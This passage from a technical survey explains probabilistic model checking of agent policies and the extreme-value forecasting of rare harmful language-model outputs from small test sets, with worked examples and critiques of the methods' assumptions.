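$$v(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,s')\,v(s')$$

A model checker such as Storm solves these equations for all states together. The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of states and transitions, so a violation that happens once in a billion runs is no harder to include than a common one. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) is a tutorial on Storm.

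Gross and Spieker also show why the policy's small probabilities matter. In a version of the game Crazy Climber, an earlier shortcut that considers only the policy's most likely action gave a collision probability of 0, but including every possible action gave 1. The property had no time limit, so even a small chance of a bad move probably added up to certainty.

The number of states is the main limit on this method. A grid game with an agent and two moving obstacles had 15,625 states and 892,165 transitions, and the calculation took 22 minutes, nearly all of it spent building the combined model. The state count equals 25³, as three objects on 25 cells would produce. A third obstacle would multiply it by 25, to about 390,000, and a realistic street has far more than three moving objects. The method also requires discrete states and actions, and a policy that depends only on the current state.

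*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same kind of check to language models that choose each action from the current state alone. Most language-model agents also use the conversation so far, so checking them this way would require a separate state for every possible conversation.

### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

A developer may have a few hundred test queries and expect millions in deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict the risk in deployment from the test queries. They estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single attempt produces the unwanted behaviour. A query that never produced it in the test may still have a probability of 1 in 100,000. They then extrapolate how the largest elicitation probability grows with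 the number of queries.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that for large n, the logarithm of −ln Q(n) should fall along a straight line as ln n increases. Suppose Q(100) is 0.0000001 and Q(1,000) is 0.0003. Then −ln Q has fallen from about 16 to about 8. If the line continues, −ln Q halves again with each tenfold increase in n, so Q(10,000) is about 0.02 and Q(100,000) about 0.14. We would then predict, from a test of 1,000 queries that looked harmless, that a deployment of 100,000 will include a query that elicits the violation about one time in seven.

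Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in the test set. They tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, with test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions.

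The forecast assumes that deployed queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that ten values are enough to estimate the shape of the tail. An attacker who adapts to the model's refusals breaks the first assumption. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, so a forecast for billions of queries would depend on the pattern continuing well beyond the range anyone has checked.

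Angell and colleagues combined this approach with importance sampling, which makes it practical to estimate the chance of any harmful answer instead of one fixed sentence. They randomly split 7,725 queries into 30% for measurement and 70% for checking, and the forecasts matched the checks well. But the queries came from 309 questions, each worded 25 ways. If the split ignored which question a query came from, as their description suggests, nearly every query used for checking was a rewording of one already measured.
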